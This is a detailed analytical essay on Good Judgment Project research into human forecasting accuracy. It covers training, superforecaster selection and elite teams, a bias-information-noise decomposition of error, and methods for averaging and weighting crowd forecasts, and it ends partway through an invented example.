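Previous experience in the tournament did not make people more accurate. In year 2, untrained veterans scored about the same as untrained newcomers, and in year 3 they did 9% worse. The project had moved its best veterans to elite teams, but they were only 2% of the group, too few for their removal to hide a large benefit.

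Within each season, both trained and untrained forecasters improved, which Chang and colleagues take as evidence that practice helps. But many questions also get easier during the season, because the outcome becomes clearer as the deadline approaches.

The researchers also found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, and called this "targeted practice". But a second forecast on the same question is an update, which can improve a person's score without any gain in skill. The project did not randomly assign people to practise more or less, so those who practised more may simply have been more motivated.

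People with more cognitive ability were also more accurate in all four years. Chang and colleagues measured cognitive ability with tests of number skills, abstract pattern puzzles, and problems with a tempting but wrong answer. They expected more able people to benefit more from training, but scenario training helped them slightly less in year 1. This pattern did not appear for probability training or in any later year. People who updated their forecasts more did not benefit more from training either.

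These analyses included only 182 to 348 people a year, so they could have missed a modest difference of this kind. The available evidence suggests that ability and training contribute separately, so an organisation that hires able people would still have a reason to train them.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Chang and colleagues analysed only people who answered more than 30 questions in a season. They argue that anyone who answered fewer probably didn't take the task seriously, and the project neither paid these people nor invited them back. But they were excluded after the random assignment, which could undo some of its benefit. If a compulsory lesson makes less diligent people quit, those who remain in the trained group will be more diligent on average than the untrained group.

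Moore and colleagues' participant counts show that in year 1, about 64% of the untrained people who worked alone made it into the analysis, compared with 53% of the trained people. In year 3, the figures were 40% and 33%. The exclusions were therefore uneven in both years, in the direction that would make training look more effective.

The difference in dropout rates can't plausibly account for the whole result, though. If untrained people had dropped out at the same rate as trained people in year 1, the untrained group would have lost about 26 more members. To create the entire gap, those 26 would need to have scored about 0.7 worse than the rest of the group, which is more than two and a half standard deviations. In year 2, the project kept 73% of untrained and 72% of trained people, yet the gap was the largest of all. Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit from training in year 1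 when they included nearly everyone who had given probability forecasts.

Veterans' choice to come back could also bias the results. If mediocre forecasters were more likely to quit after being trained, the returning trained group would look better each year. Comparing only newcomers avoids this problem. In year 1, everyone was a newcomer, and the gap was 0.12 or 0.13. In the next three years, trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7%. None of these differences is statistically significant alone, but pooling them gives a gap of about 0.07 on the standardised scale, which is unlikely to be luck. Veterans had larger gaps than newcomers in years 2 and 3, which could be because they had been trained more than once or because of who chose to return.

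Trained people also updated more often. In year 1, they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for the untrained group, and they were ahead in every later year too. (The year 3 figure of 4.27 for trained people must be wrong if the paper's other figures are right, since they averaged 113 forecasts each and had to answer more than 30 questions, which is under 3.8 per question.) Chang and colleagues estimate that extra updating produced about 0.02 of the gap in years 1 and 3, and they found no significant contribution in the other two years. Most of the benefit therefore came from something else. Longer hours are probably not the explanation, since in year 4 trained forecasters spent 3.7 hours a week on the tournament and untrained ones 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

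Less attention has gone to which questions people answered. Moore and colleagues report that, among people working alone, trained forecasters attempted an average of 73 questions in year 2 and untrained forecasters 83. In year 3 the averages were 48 and 58, and by then the course explicitly told trainees to look for questions where they had an advantage. Standardised scores don't correct for how much a person knows about a question, so some of the benefit of training may come from skipping unfamiliar subjects. That is sensible in a tournament, but analysts can't do it when a manager assigns their questions.

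It is also unclear which part of the course improved accuracy. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the project wanted to win the tournament, so it combined whatever seemed likely to help. It did not test each principle separately, which they recommend doing in future. The closest it came to such a test was in year 1, when scenario training and probability training worked equally well among people working alone. Both courses may have taught something useful, since both covered common biases, or any course might have helped by making people think more carefully. A control group that took an hour-long lesson on an unrelated subject could have settled this, but the project's control group received no lesson.

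The participants were not typical of the public either. About two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and 83% were men. They had volunteered for months of forecasting in return for a gift certificate worth at most $250. Chang and colleagues see the volunteers' motivation as an advantage over the usual experiments on undergraduates, who often have little interest in the task. Intelligence analysts are probably closer to these volunteers in education than the public is, but employees whose boss sends them on a course may be less keen to use what they learn. Random assignment makes the comparison among the volunteers fair, but it can't show how much other people would benefit.

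Chang and colleagues suggest that more intensive training would probably help more, since this course was so short. That is plausible but untested, because the project never randomly varied the length of the course. The gap was also smaller in the two years when the course covered the most material.

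## The superforecasters: picking the top two per cent and putting them in teams

After its first season, the Good Judgment Project took its most accurate forecasters out of their groups and had them work together. It called this "tracking", after the practice of teaching pupils in classes of similar ability. In their 2014 paper on the first two seasons, Mellers and colleagues reasoned that tracking would show whether success came from luck or skill, because lucky forecasters would fall back towards the average in year 2, while skilled ones would stay ahead and might even improve by working with other accurate forecasters. But that possible benefit makes the result hard to interpret, because forecasters who stayed ahead may have done so thanks to their new teammates.

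### How the project chose them

In year 1, the project combined three training conditions with four ways of working to make 12 groups. It took the five best people from each group, 60 in all, and put them in five teams of 12. The 60 were closer to the top 3% than the top 2% of the 2,246 people who had started the season.

The project chose the best forecasters within each group, so someone who had worked alone without training competed only against others who had done the same. If it had taken the 60 best scores overall, it would have picked too many people from trained teams.

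*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule in more detail. Forecasters had to answer at least 45 questions to qualify. The project then ranked them by their average Brier score, using other people's average score for any question they had skipped. If someone declined the invitation, it went to the next person on the list.

The project gave forecasters the average score on each question they skipped. Suppose two people each beat the average by 0.10 on every question they answer. If one answers all 85 questions that closed in year 1, that person finishes 0.10 ahead of the average. If the other answers only 45, that person finishes about 0.05 ahead. The project was therefore selecting people partly for their willingness to answer a lot of questions, as well as for their accuracy.

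Fifteen of the 60 must have come from the prediction markets, where individuals had no Brier scores, so the project presumably ranked them by earnings.

Slate Star Codex points out that there is no evidence of a natural break between superforecasters and everyone else, though the name suggests a distinct kind of person. Any group of forecasters has a top two per cent, whether or not its members differ in kind from the rest. The people who just missed the cut were probably almost as good as those who just made it, which helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of the teams.

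### How they did in year 2

Mellers and colleagues give average Brier scores for forecasts made at different times while a question was open. They include only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
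| Trained, in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved scores by 0.03 for people working alone and 0.04 for people in teams. Working in a team improved scores by 0.07 or 0.08. All the superforecasters also had training and worked in teams, so the right comparison is with the trained teams, which they beat by another 0.09.

These are ordinary Brier scores, which don't adjust for question difficulty, but superforecasters don't seem to have been picking easy questions, since they answered 95 on average, compared with 61 for members of regular teams. They also led by a wide margin on standardised scores. They were better calibrated than the trained teams, and much of their advantage came from better resolution.

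The project assigned people to the first four groups largely at random, so the differences between those groups measure the effects of training and teamwork. The superforecasters' lead also reflects whatever made them forecast well in year 1.

### Evidence that skill lasts

The best evidence of lasting skill comes from people who were never superforecasters. In their 2015 study, Mellers and colleagues found that the scores of 743 forecasters had an internal consistency of 0.88 over 199 questions. They left out the elite teams because those teams' experience had been so different. Elite teammates therefore can't explain why the 100 people with the best early scores stayed 0.54 ahead of the 100 with the worst.

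The forecasters' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.29, so the two groups were almost two standard deviations apart. Mellers and colleagues describe the gap as more than half a standard deviation because they measure it against the spread of scores on a single question. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger gap implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between people's early and later scores, which is impressive because each early score rested on only about 15 questions.

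Some of this stability comes from the conditions people worked in, because many stayed in the same condition for both years. Training and teamwork together explained about 12% of the differences in accuracy, so they could account for perhaps 0.12 of the 0.6. Most of the stability must have come from the people themselves, including how hard they habitually worked.

Forecasters who did well on one kind of question also tended to do well on others. Mellers and colleagues found this whether they sorted the questions by region, by format or by how long they stayed open, and a single underlying factor accounted for a large part of the differences between forecasters. Someone who was good on Latin America, for example, was probably also good on the eurozone. This is reassuring for an organisation that wants to select generalists, although all the questions were about politics and economics.

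Two other figures that often appear in discussions of superforecasters come from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*: a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' scores in consecutive years, and a 70% chance that a superforecaster remains one the following year. Neither figure appears in the project's 2014 paper or its 2015 study of the 743 forecasters. The correlation is for forecasters in general, while the 70% covers only superforecasters, who had the benefit of elite teams.

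With a correlation of 0.65 and a bell curve, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year should reach the top 2% the next, yet 70% of superforecasters kept their status. Either the elite teams helped them keep it, or the project used an easier standard. The standard was probably easier in year 2, because 70% of the 60 superforecasters is 42 people, more than the 33 who would make up the top 2% of that year's 1,648 participants. The 70% is therefore weak evidence about how long individual skill lasts.

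*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's 2015 paper, reports that the superforecasters defied expectations of regression to the mean two years in a row. With a correlation of 0.65, people chosen for extreme scores should lose about a third of their lead. If the superforecasters lost none of it, something must have improved their forecasts by about enough to offset the luck in their earlier scores.

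### What accurate forecasters have in common

If superforecasters were born with their skill, tests of ability might identify them. Mellers and colleagues tested the 743 forecasters before each season and compared the results with their accuracy. Positive numbers mean that people with more of the quality tested were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
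| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions answered | −0.07 (could be chance) |

Actively open-minded thinking means looking for evidence against one's own view and taking it seriously. Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one, was not a significant predictor here. But the researchers measured it with a single question asking people which they were.

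The correlations for intelligence are probably lower than they would be among the general public, because almost all the volunteers were clever, which left little variation in intelligence to explain differences in accuracy. The project had in effect selected for ability before it chose any superforecasters. The volunteers averaged 2.10 out of 3 on a test of problems with tempting wrong answers, nearly the same as students at MIT (2.18), and they did considerably better than first-year students at the University of Toronto on a test of abstract patterns.

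Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. The correlation between accuracy and the pattern test was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice may let less gifted people catch up. That would favour training, but it is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' finding that veterans of the tournament were no more accurate than newcomers. People may also have learned to copy each other's methods, or the later questions may have depended less on this kind of reasoning.

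The number of forecasts per question was the best predictor of accuracy, partly because the project's daily scoring rewarded updating. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the link with updating disappeared. The links with intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork remained strong, so they don't depend on revising forecasts.

Together, all these measures except the number of questions answered explained about 41% of the differences in accuracy. The rest came from luck and qualities that nobody measured. A past record can reflect those qualities, but it can't show whether people were born with them or acquired them.

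There is also some evidence that one of the superforecasters' most distinctive habits can be learned. They made finer distinctions between probabilities than other people, such as choosing 53% over 50%. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding forecasts to seven equally spaced values made superforecasters' average Brier scores about 10% worse, compared with 3% for trained teams and 0.5% for untrained people working alone. Across the project's forecasters, useful precision was associated with training, effort and time spent in the tournament, but not with education or cognitive ability. Precision therefore doesn't seem to be inborn, though this isn't proof that it can be taught, because keener people may have chosen to put in more effort.

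### What came with the promotion

Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asking whether superforecasters are different people or people who do different things. In year 2 they did do different things, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams and 1.4 among people working alone. They also answered more questions, so the average superforecaster made roughly 740 forecasts in the season, compared with about 100 for the average member of a regular team.

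Promotion to the elite teams seems to have made people work harder, and the project had probably not just picked people who were already updating constantly. None of the 743 ordinary forecasters averaged more than 6.33 forecasts per question over the two years, which is below the average for superforecasters, though a few very heavy updaters could have pulled that average up. If the people who were promoted had already been updating at the superforecasters' rate, the groups they left should have become less active. Instead, the average in those groups rose slightly between the two years, from 1.3 to 1.4 forecasts per question for people working alone and from 1.5 to 1.6 in teams.

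There were several reasons why it might. The title of superforecaster gave people something to live up to. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that superforecasters had special forums for collaborating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of elite teams were also more likely than others to share relevant news and ask each other questions. Mellers and colleagues say in their 2019 chapter that the wish not to disappoint teammates was a stronger incentive than they could have imagined.

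Horowitz and colleagues found similar differences in the comments that forecasters wrote to explain their predictions. Members of elite teams wrote longer explanations and kept discussing a question after their first comment. More of them also took part. The most active member of an elite team typically wrote about four times as many comments as the average member. In ordinary teams, one person often wrote at least eight times the average, which was most of the team's comments. Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, even after the researchers accounted for whether the team was elite or trained.

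It is hard to say how much of this came from the people and how much from the setting. Talkative, curious people are likely to be that way anywhere, but they will also write more when 11 others reply with good questions than when nobody answers.

Continual updating doesn't seem to fully explain why superforecasters did well, because they were already ahead in the first week. They scored 0.25 that week, while trained teams scored 0.40, and this lead of 0.15 was bigger than their lead of 0.09 later on. Their first-week forecasts were about as good as those that untrained people working alone made in the last week, when many of the outcomes had become fairly clear.

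Constant updating therefore can't be the main reason for their lead, although it must have helped them keep it. But a good first-week score could still reflect teammates' help and extra effort as well as ability. A superforecaster could read teammates' comments and spend an extra hour on research before making a first forecast, then revise it twice within the week.

### People who just made the cut and people who just missed it

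Horowitz and colleagues used the project's cut-off to estimate the effect of joining an elite team. Their method, regression discontinuity, compares people just above and just below a cut-off, who are almost the same. The last person invited might have beaten the first person to miss out by a tiny margin, which could easily be luck. If the invitation made no difference, people on either side should also be almost equally accurate in year 2, so a sudden jump in scores at the cut-off would be an effect of the invitation.

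The researchers reconstructed the project's ranking, with its threshold of 45 questions, and set the cut-off in each group to zero. They then compared people's positions in year 1 with their standardised scores in year 2, including only those who had answered at least 30 questions that year. They counted everyone who received an invitation as invited, even those who declined, because otherwise the more motivated people would have ended up on one side of the comparison.

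They found a jump of 0.265, with an error range of about 0.20 to 0.33. That is nearly one standard deviation of the differences between forecasters, and clearly larger than the gap of 0.15 between trained and untrained people working alone in the same year. It is also about enough to offset the superforecasters' expected regression to the mean, which would have been around 0.25 with a correlation of 0.65.

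The analysis separates the effect of the promotion from the effect of being a good forecaster, at least for people near the cut-off. The two groups had about the same skill, and one did much better after joining an elite team. It is harder to say which part of the promotion mattered, because every superforecaster had both a team and training. The people who missed out went back to ordinary conditions, where about half would have worked alone and about half would have had no probability training.

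As a rough estimate, the correlations in the 2015 study of the 743 forecasters imply that working in a team improved standardised scores by about 0.17 and training by about 0.10. If half of the people just below the cut-off lacked a team and half lacked training, moving all of them into ordinary trained teams would have improved their average score by about 0.14. Perhaps half of the jump therefore came from things that any forecaster could have been given. The remaining 0.13 or so would be the effect of being in an elite team, including better teammates, the title and the extra motivation. This assumes that good forecasters gain as much from a team and a course as other people, which may not be true.

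Another reason for caution is that the estimate depends on a small number of people above the cut-off, because no more than about 45 people from the groups with Brier scores could have joined elite teams. The elite teams may also look better by comparison because people who narrowly missed out might have gone back to teams that had just lost their most useful contributor. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, a superforecaster named Hatch remembers that some of the better members of his original team "disappeared".

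On the other hand, counting people who declined the invitation makes the estimate smaller than the effect of joining. The requirement of 30 questions probably also lowers the estimate, because people who lost interest after missing the cut would have dropped out of the comparison, leaving the keener ones.

Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show why elite teams did better. The members might have had more information between them, or analysed the same information more carefully. The estimate also applies only to people near the cut-off. The best forecaster in the tournament may have gained less from good teammates, and an average forecaster placed in an elite team might have gained more, or might have struggled to keep up.

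### Discovered or created

The project's researchers concluded in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". They give four explanations for superforecasters' performance: cognitive abilities and styles, skills specific to forecasting, motivation and commitment, and enriched environments. They think these reinforce each other. For example, a curious person follows the news more closely, which gives teammates more to discuss, and the discussion makes the work more enjoyable.

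This seems right. Some of the 743 ordinary forecasters stayed better than others without special treatment, and the jump at the cut-off shows that special treatment made good forecasters even better. But "partly" could mean anything from a tenth to nine-tenths. The 2019 chapter lists finding talented people and putting them in elite teams as two separate reasons for the project's success, although the project never tried one without the other.

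A clean test would select top scorers as the project did, then randomly assign half of them to elite teams. The rest would stay in their old conditions without being told that they had qualified. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of promotion. Comparing the top scorers who stayed behind with average forecasters in the same conditions would show the effect of selection alone. To separate the effect of elite teammates from that of the title, the organiser could also give some randomly chosen average forecasters the title, the special forum and each other's company. If they started making seven forecasts per question, much of that increase would be due to the title.

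*Crowd Prediction Systems* compares small elite crowds in prediction markets with elite crowds in team polls. The comparison helps decide how elite forecasters should work, but it can't show how much of their accuracy came from selection, because both crowds are elite.

The clean test would need a very large tournament. An organiser would need about 80 people in each of the two elite groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, assuming that top forecasters differ from each other as much as ordinary ones do. Finding 160 people in the top 2% would take 8,000 forecasters, more than three times as many as the Good Judgment Project had in its first year. The real number would be higher, because team members influence each other and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of people working alone.

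## Bias, information and noise: why each method works and what averaging leaves of it

Training, teamwork and promotion to an elite team were all associated with better forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, but they may have corrected different kinds of error. This matters to an organisation that averages its forecasters' answers, because averaging already removes some errors but not others.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as expecting too much change. Lack of information means that forecasters don't have facts that bear on the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

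### How the model separates them

The paper introduces the idea with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The last column shows the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Informed: sees the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.25 |
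| Biased: thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.40 |
| Noisy: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.50 |

The informed and noisy forecasters both say 50% half the time and 0% the other half, so a single round can't show which is which. Over many rounds, the informed forecaster's answers rise and fall with the outcome and the noisy forecaster's don't. The model applies the same reasoning to real events:

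1. Imagine adding up everything that pushes towards or against an event. If the total is positive, the event happens. Across questions, the totals follow a bell curve.
2. Each forecaster forms an impression of the total. Bias is the average gap between impression and total. Information is how far the two move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (omniscience). Noise is whatever variation in the impressions remains.
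3. The forecaster turns the impression into a probability, unaware of any bias or noise in it.
4. Researchers take a treated and an untreated group who answered the same questions, and estimate which levels of bias, information and noise best explain each group's forecasts.
5. They replace the untreated group's levels with the treated group's, one at a time, and calculate how much each change improves the Brier score. The order matters, because extra information is of little use if noise drowns it out, so they average over all six possible orders.

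The event happens if Z\* > 0, where Z\* has mean μ\* and variance 1. The impression Z has mean μ\* + μ, variance γ + δ, and covariance γ with Z\*, where μ is bias, γ is information and δ is noise. The forecast is Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability.

### What training, teams and promotion changed

Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and coded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. These are their main estimates for forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved. Each comparison used 87 to 191 questions, and the starting levels differ partly because the questions were different.

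| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained → trained, working alone | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| Untrained → trained, in teams | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.51 |
| Alone → in teams, untrained | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.07 → 0.74 |
| Alone → in teams, trained | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 |

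Most groups expected too much change. About 19% of the questions ended in a change, and a bias of 0.46 would by itself raise the average forecast to about 33%.

Noise fell in every comparison, and under the model, the probability that each fall was real is almost 100%. The next table shows how much of the untreated group's Brier score each part removed.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
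|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Training, in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Teams, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Teams, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Superforecasters, against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 33.3% |

For people working alone, nearly 90% of the benefit of training came from less noise, which is surprising because the course's designers meant it to reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues suggest that starting from a base rate keeps forecasts steadier, and that training helps people turn vague hunches into numbers. They also warn that such explanations are easy to invent afterwards.

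Noise lowers resolution because it weakens the link between forecasts and outcomes. The estimates are therefore consistent with the project's earlier finding that training improved resolution. In the model, the squared correlation between a person's impression and the total that decides the event is γ²/(γ + δ). For people working alone, training raised this from about 0.09 to 0.11 with no gain in information. It was about 0.41 for superforecasters and 0.18 for ordinary trained teams.

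Published accounts are inconsistent about which methods reduced bias. The 2021 paper says that only teaming did, as does *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, an article Satopää wrote for his business school's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge. But both also describe superforecasters as the least biased group, and the paper attributes almost a third of their lead over trained teams to lower bias.

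The evidence that bias fell is stronger for teams than for superforecasters. For teams, the probability that it fell was 99% or more. For superforecasters, it was 73% compared with trained teams and 90% compared with untrained people working alone. Superforecasters were probably less biased a month before the outcome, but the evidence is weak. About ten days before, they were more biased than ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to win by forecasting 0% while the event could still happen.

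Teams and superforecasters clearly gained information and trained individuals didn't, but there is a 97% probability that training also increased information within teams. INSEAD Knowledge's rule of thumb, which attributes half of the improvement to less noise and a quarter each to less bias and more information, is roughly right for superforecasters but quite wrong for training.

### What could undermine these estimates

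The model treats everyone in a group as having the same bias. If half of a group habitually forecasts too high and the other half too low, the group's bias is close to zero and the disagreement counts as noise. Training could therefore have corrected many personal biases and still appear to have reduced only noise. This makes little difference to a panel's average forecast, because opposite biases also cancel there.

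Overconfidence also counts as noise, because it makes forecasts more extreme than the evidence justifies, so hedging can reduce noise. Trained people working alone seem to have done more than learn to hedge. Hedging alone would also have lowered their measured information, because their forecasts would have moved less with events, but that estimate stayed at 0.34.

The model also treats whatever it can't otherwise explain as noise, so a poor fit can look like noise. Two results suggest that the fit is imperfect. The model implies that superforecasters should score 33% better than trained teams, but superforecasters averaged about 0.16 and trained teams about 0.28, a difference of 43%. Letting the groups differ in information also did little to improve the model's predictions on new data.

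How the researchers treated forecasts of complete certainty may also matter. The model can't use a forecast of exactly 0%, so they changed it to 0.01%. On the model's scale, 0.01% is as far from 1% as 1% is from 17%. A few people who often forecast 0% could therefore account for much of a group's noise, and a course that broke this habit would look very effective.

The other assumptions seem less worrying. The model requires questions to be unrelated, and forecasts on different questions correlated at only 0.12 on average. In simulations, Satopää and colleagues recovered the right answers fairly well when they mildly violated this assumption or replaced the bell curve. They also ran a small experiment in which people predicted computer players' moves in a repeated game. When the researchers added information, noise or bias, the model detected each change.

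The model still can't separate the effect of selecting superforecasters from the effects of their elite teams.

### What averaging removes

If 20 noisy forecasters in the coin game each mistake a different unrelated toss for the first one, about half will say 50% and half 0%. Their average will be close to 25% and will score about 0.375 instead of 0.50. But if all 20 think the coin favours heads and say 36%, their average is also 36%, so averaging doesn't help.

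The same principle limits how much noise reduction can help a panel. In an example with invented figures, each person has an avoidable error of 0.10, made up of 0.04 that everyone shares and 0.06 of individual noise. Averaging n people divides independent noise by n, so a panel of 20 has an avoidable error of 0.04 + 0.06/20 = 0.043.

| Forecast | Error | With half the noise | With half the shared error |
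|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.100 | 0.070 (−30%) | 0.080 (−20%) |
| Average of 3, independent noise | 0.060 | 0.050 (−17%) | 0.040 (−33%) |
| Average of 20, independent noise | 0.043 | 0.0415 (−3.5%) | 0.023 (−47%) |
| Average of 20, noise correlated at 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.050 (−17%) | 0.040 (−33%) |

A course that halves noise cuts one person's error by 30% but the panel's by only 3.5%. Reducing the error its members share helps the panel much more.

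The last row shows how much averaging depends on the noise being independent. If the noise in any two people's forecasts has correlation r, the average of n forecasts keeps r + (1 − r)/n of the noise variance, even if the noise is unrelated to the outcome. For example, panel members who all read the same alarming headline will overreact together. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 20 reduces noise no better than three people whose noise is independent. Training to reduce noise would therefore still be valuable after averaging if it reduced this shared noise or if the panel were very small.

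Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the same model to averages of the project's forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. For untrained people working alone, averaging reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.14. It also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.04, so the net improvement was 0.10. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 improved the score only slightly more. This supports the illustration, in which most of the noise reduction from averaging comes from the first few people.

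However, the illustration leaves out that a simple average tends to end up too close to 50%, because noise can lower a forecast near 100% by a lot but can barely raise it, and the reverse is true near 0%. Averaging on the bell-curve scale and then converting back largely avoids this. For example, the simple average of 99% and 80% is 89.5%, while averaging on the bell-curve scale gives about 94%.

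If averaging removed all individual noise, little of the benefit of training would remain. For people working alone, only 0.8 percentage points of the 7% improvement came from anything other than noise reduction, and for teams 2.2 points of the 12.2%. The superforecasters' lead over trained teams would keep 16.4 points of its 33.3%, though 10 of those 16.4 points depend on the uncertain estimate of bias. These remaining gains are lower limits, because forecasters share some noise that averaging would not remove. A direct test would compare the averaged forecasts of trained and untrained people on the same questions.

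### Small elite crowds against large ones

So selecting people only because they are less noisy may not help a panel. In the illustration, a panel of five people with half the usual noise but the same shared error would have an average error of 0.046, slightly worse than a panel of 20 ordinary people. If the five also knew more, which lowered their shared error to 0.03, their average error would be 0.036. To make up for the smaller panel, the people selected have to be better informed.

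In the Good Judgment Project, it seems to have done so. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compares combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary participants on 136 questions in the project's last season. The ordinary crowds were more than three times as large.

| Method | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 | 27% |
| Teams, weighted formula | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
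| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |

The teams had 139 elite and 430 ordinary members, and the markets had 122 elite and 404 ordinary traders. The elite advantage came entirely from better resolution. In the teams, the elite and ordinary crowds were almost equally well calibrated, but resolution was 0.44 for the elite and 0.37 for the rest. We would expect this if averaging had removed most of the individual noise and left a difference in knowledge.

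The market result is especially useful for judging selection. Elite traders worked independently, as ordinary traders did, so discussion with elite teammates can't explain their lead that season. About two-thirds of them had earned their place in an ordinary market the season before. But elite traders also had the title and invitations to workshops with travel paid, and they could learn from prices set by other good traders. The elite crowds were also very active, so some of their advantage may come from effort.

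Elite crowds didn't need many people to forecast well. When the researchers averaged only two of the ten elite teams (24 to 28 people), the mean score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176. Every pair of teams they tried still beat the 430 ordinary team members, even with the weighted formula. The researchers suggest having at least five to ten forecasters available for each question. They also expect that taking the top 5% instead of the top 2% would do little harm, although this wasn't tried in the project.

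Goldstein, McAfee and Suri reached a similar conclusion with far more people in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, a study of fantasy football. Participants in the game pick squads of real Premier League players and each week name one player as captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 participants by their experience and results in previous seasons, then treated their choices of captain in the 2012–13 season as votes.

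| Whose choice of captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One random participant | 212 on average |
| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | About 280 |
| Most popular choice of the top 10,000, or any smaller top group | Over 300 |

About 93% of the top 10,000 individually scored below 300 points, so their crowd still outperformed most of its members. A random group of about 30 did as well as the whole crowd, which is more evidence that adding people soon stops helping. These results are for votes rather than probabilities. Participants could also choose captains only from their own squads, so some of the better participants' advantage may come from having bought better players.

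Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when adding a weaker member harms a crowd that decides by majority vote. A new member helps if their accuracy is above chance by at least about half as much as the existing average is. If members pick the better of two options 70% of the time, adding someone who is right 60% of the time improves the vote, while adding someone who is right 59% of the time makes it worse. This assumes that votes are independent and count equally.

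A similar calculation for averaged probabilities allows for more noise. If everyone shares the same error, a new member improves the average as long as their noise is less than about twice the panel's. An organisation therefore has little reason to exclude somewhat erratic people. It has more reason to exclude those who know much less than the others or who make the same mistake as everyone else.

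### Weighting people instead of excluding them

An organisation can also keep everyone and give more weight to forecasters with good records. The weighted formula in *Crowd Prediction Systems* gave the most accurate ordinary team member about 16 times the weight of a typical one. It also favoured recent forecasts and moved the average away from 50%, so 80% became about 89%. Together, these steps improved the ordinary teams' score from 0.228 to 0.203. A simple average of the elite crowd scored 0.166, so choosing the crowd mattered more than the formula.

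Weighting by accuracy may have contributed little to the formula's gain. Satopää and colleagues tested weights based on past accuracy and updating, a preference for recent forecasts, and a correction that shifts the average and makes it more or less extreme. The correction alone did about as well as any combination. Goldstein and colleagues likewise found that weighting votes by predicted skill added very little.

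### What a small panel can lose

A smaller panel may lose knowledge that only a few people have. Suppose that in the coin game one person sees the first toss, another sees the second, and both tosses are heads. Each person correctly forecasts 50%, so their average is also 50%, although between them they know that the answer is 100%. A conversation or a prediction market could combine the two facts. But if the organiser had dropped one of them to keep the panel small, no method could have recovered the answer.

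This risk seems to have been small among superforecasters. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging their forecasts worked about as well as more complicated methods for combining scattered information, except shortly before the outcome. Most of their remaining disagreement was therefore probably noise. But these forecasters shared news in teams all season. Experts who work separately and know different things could lose more from averaging, or from a smaller panel.

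One way to protect diversity is to judge people by what they add to the crowd instead of by their own accuracy. Budescu and Chen proposed doing this by scoring the crowd with and without each person's forecasts, then giving weight only to those who improve it. An invented example with two questions shows why the results can differ:

| Forecaster or crowd | Event that happened | Event that didn't | Brier score |
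|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Bob | 90% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Cal | 40% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Average of all three | 73% | 47% | 0.29 |
| Average without Cal | 90% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Average without Ann | 65% | 40% | 0.28 |

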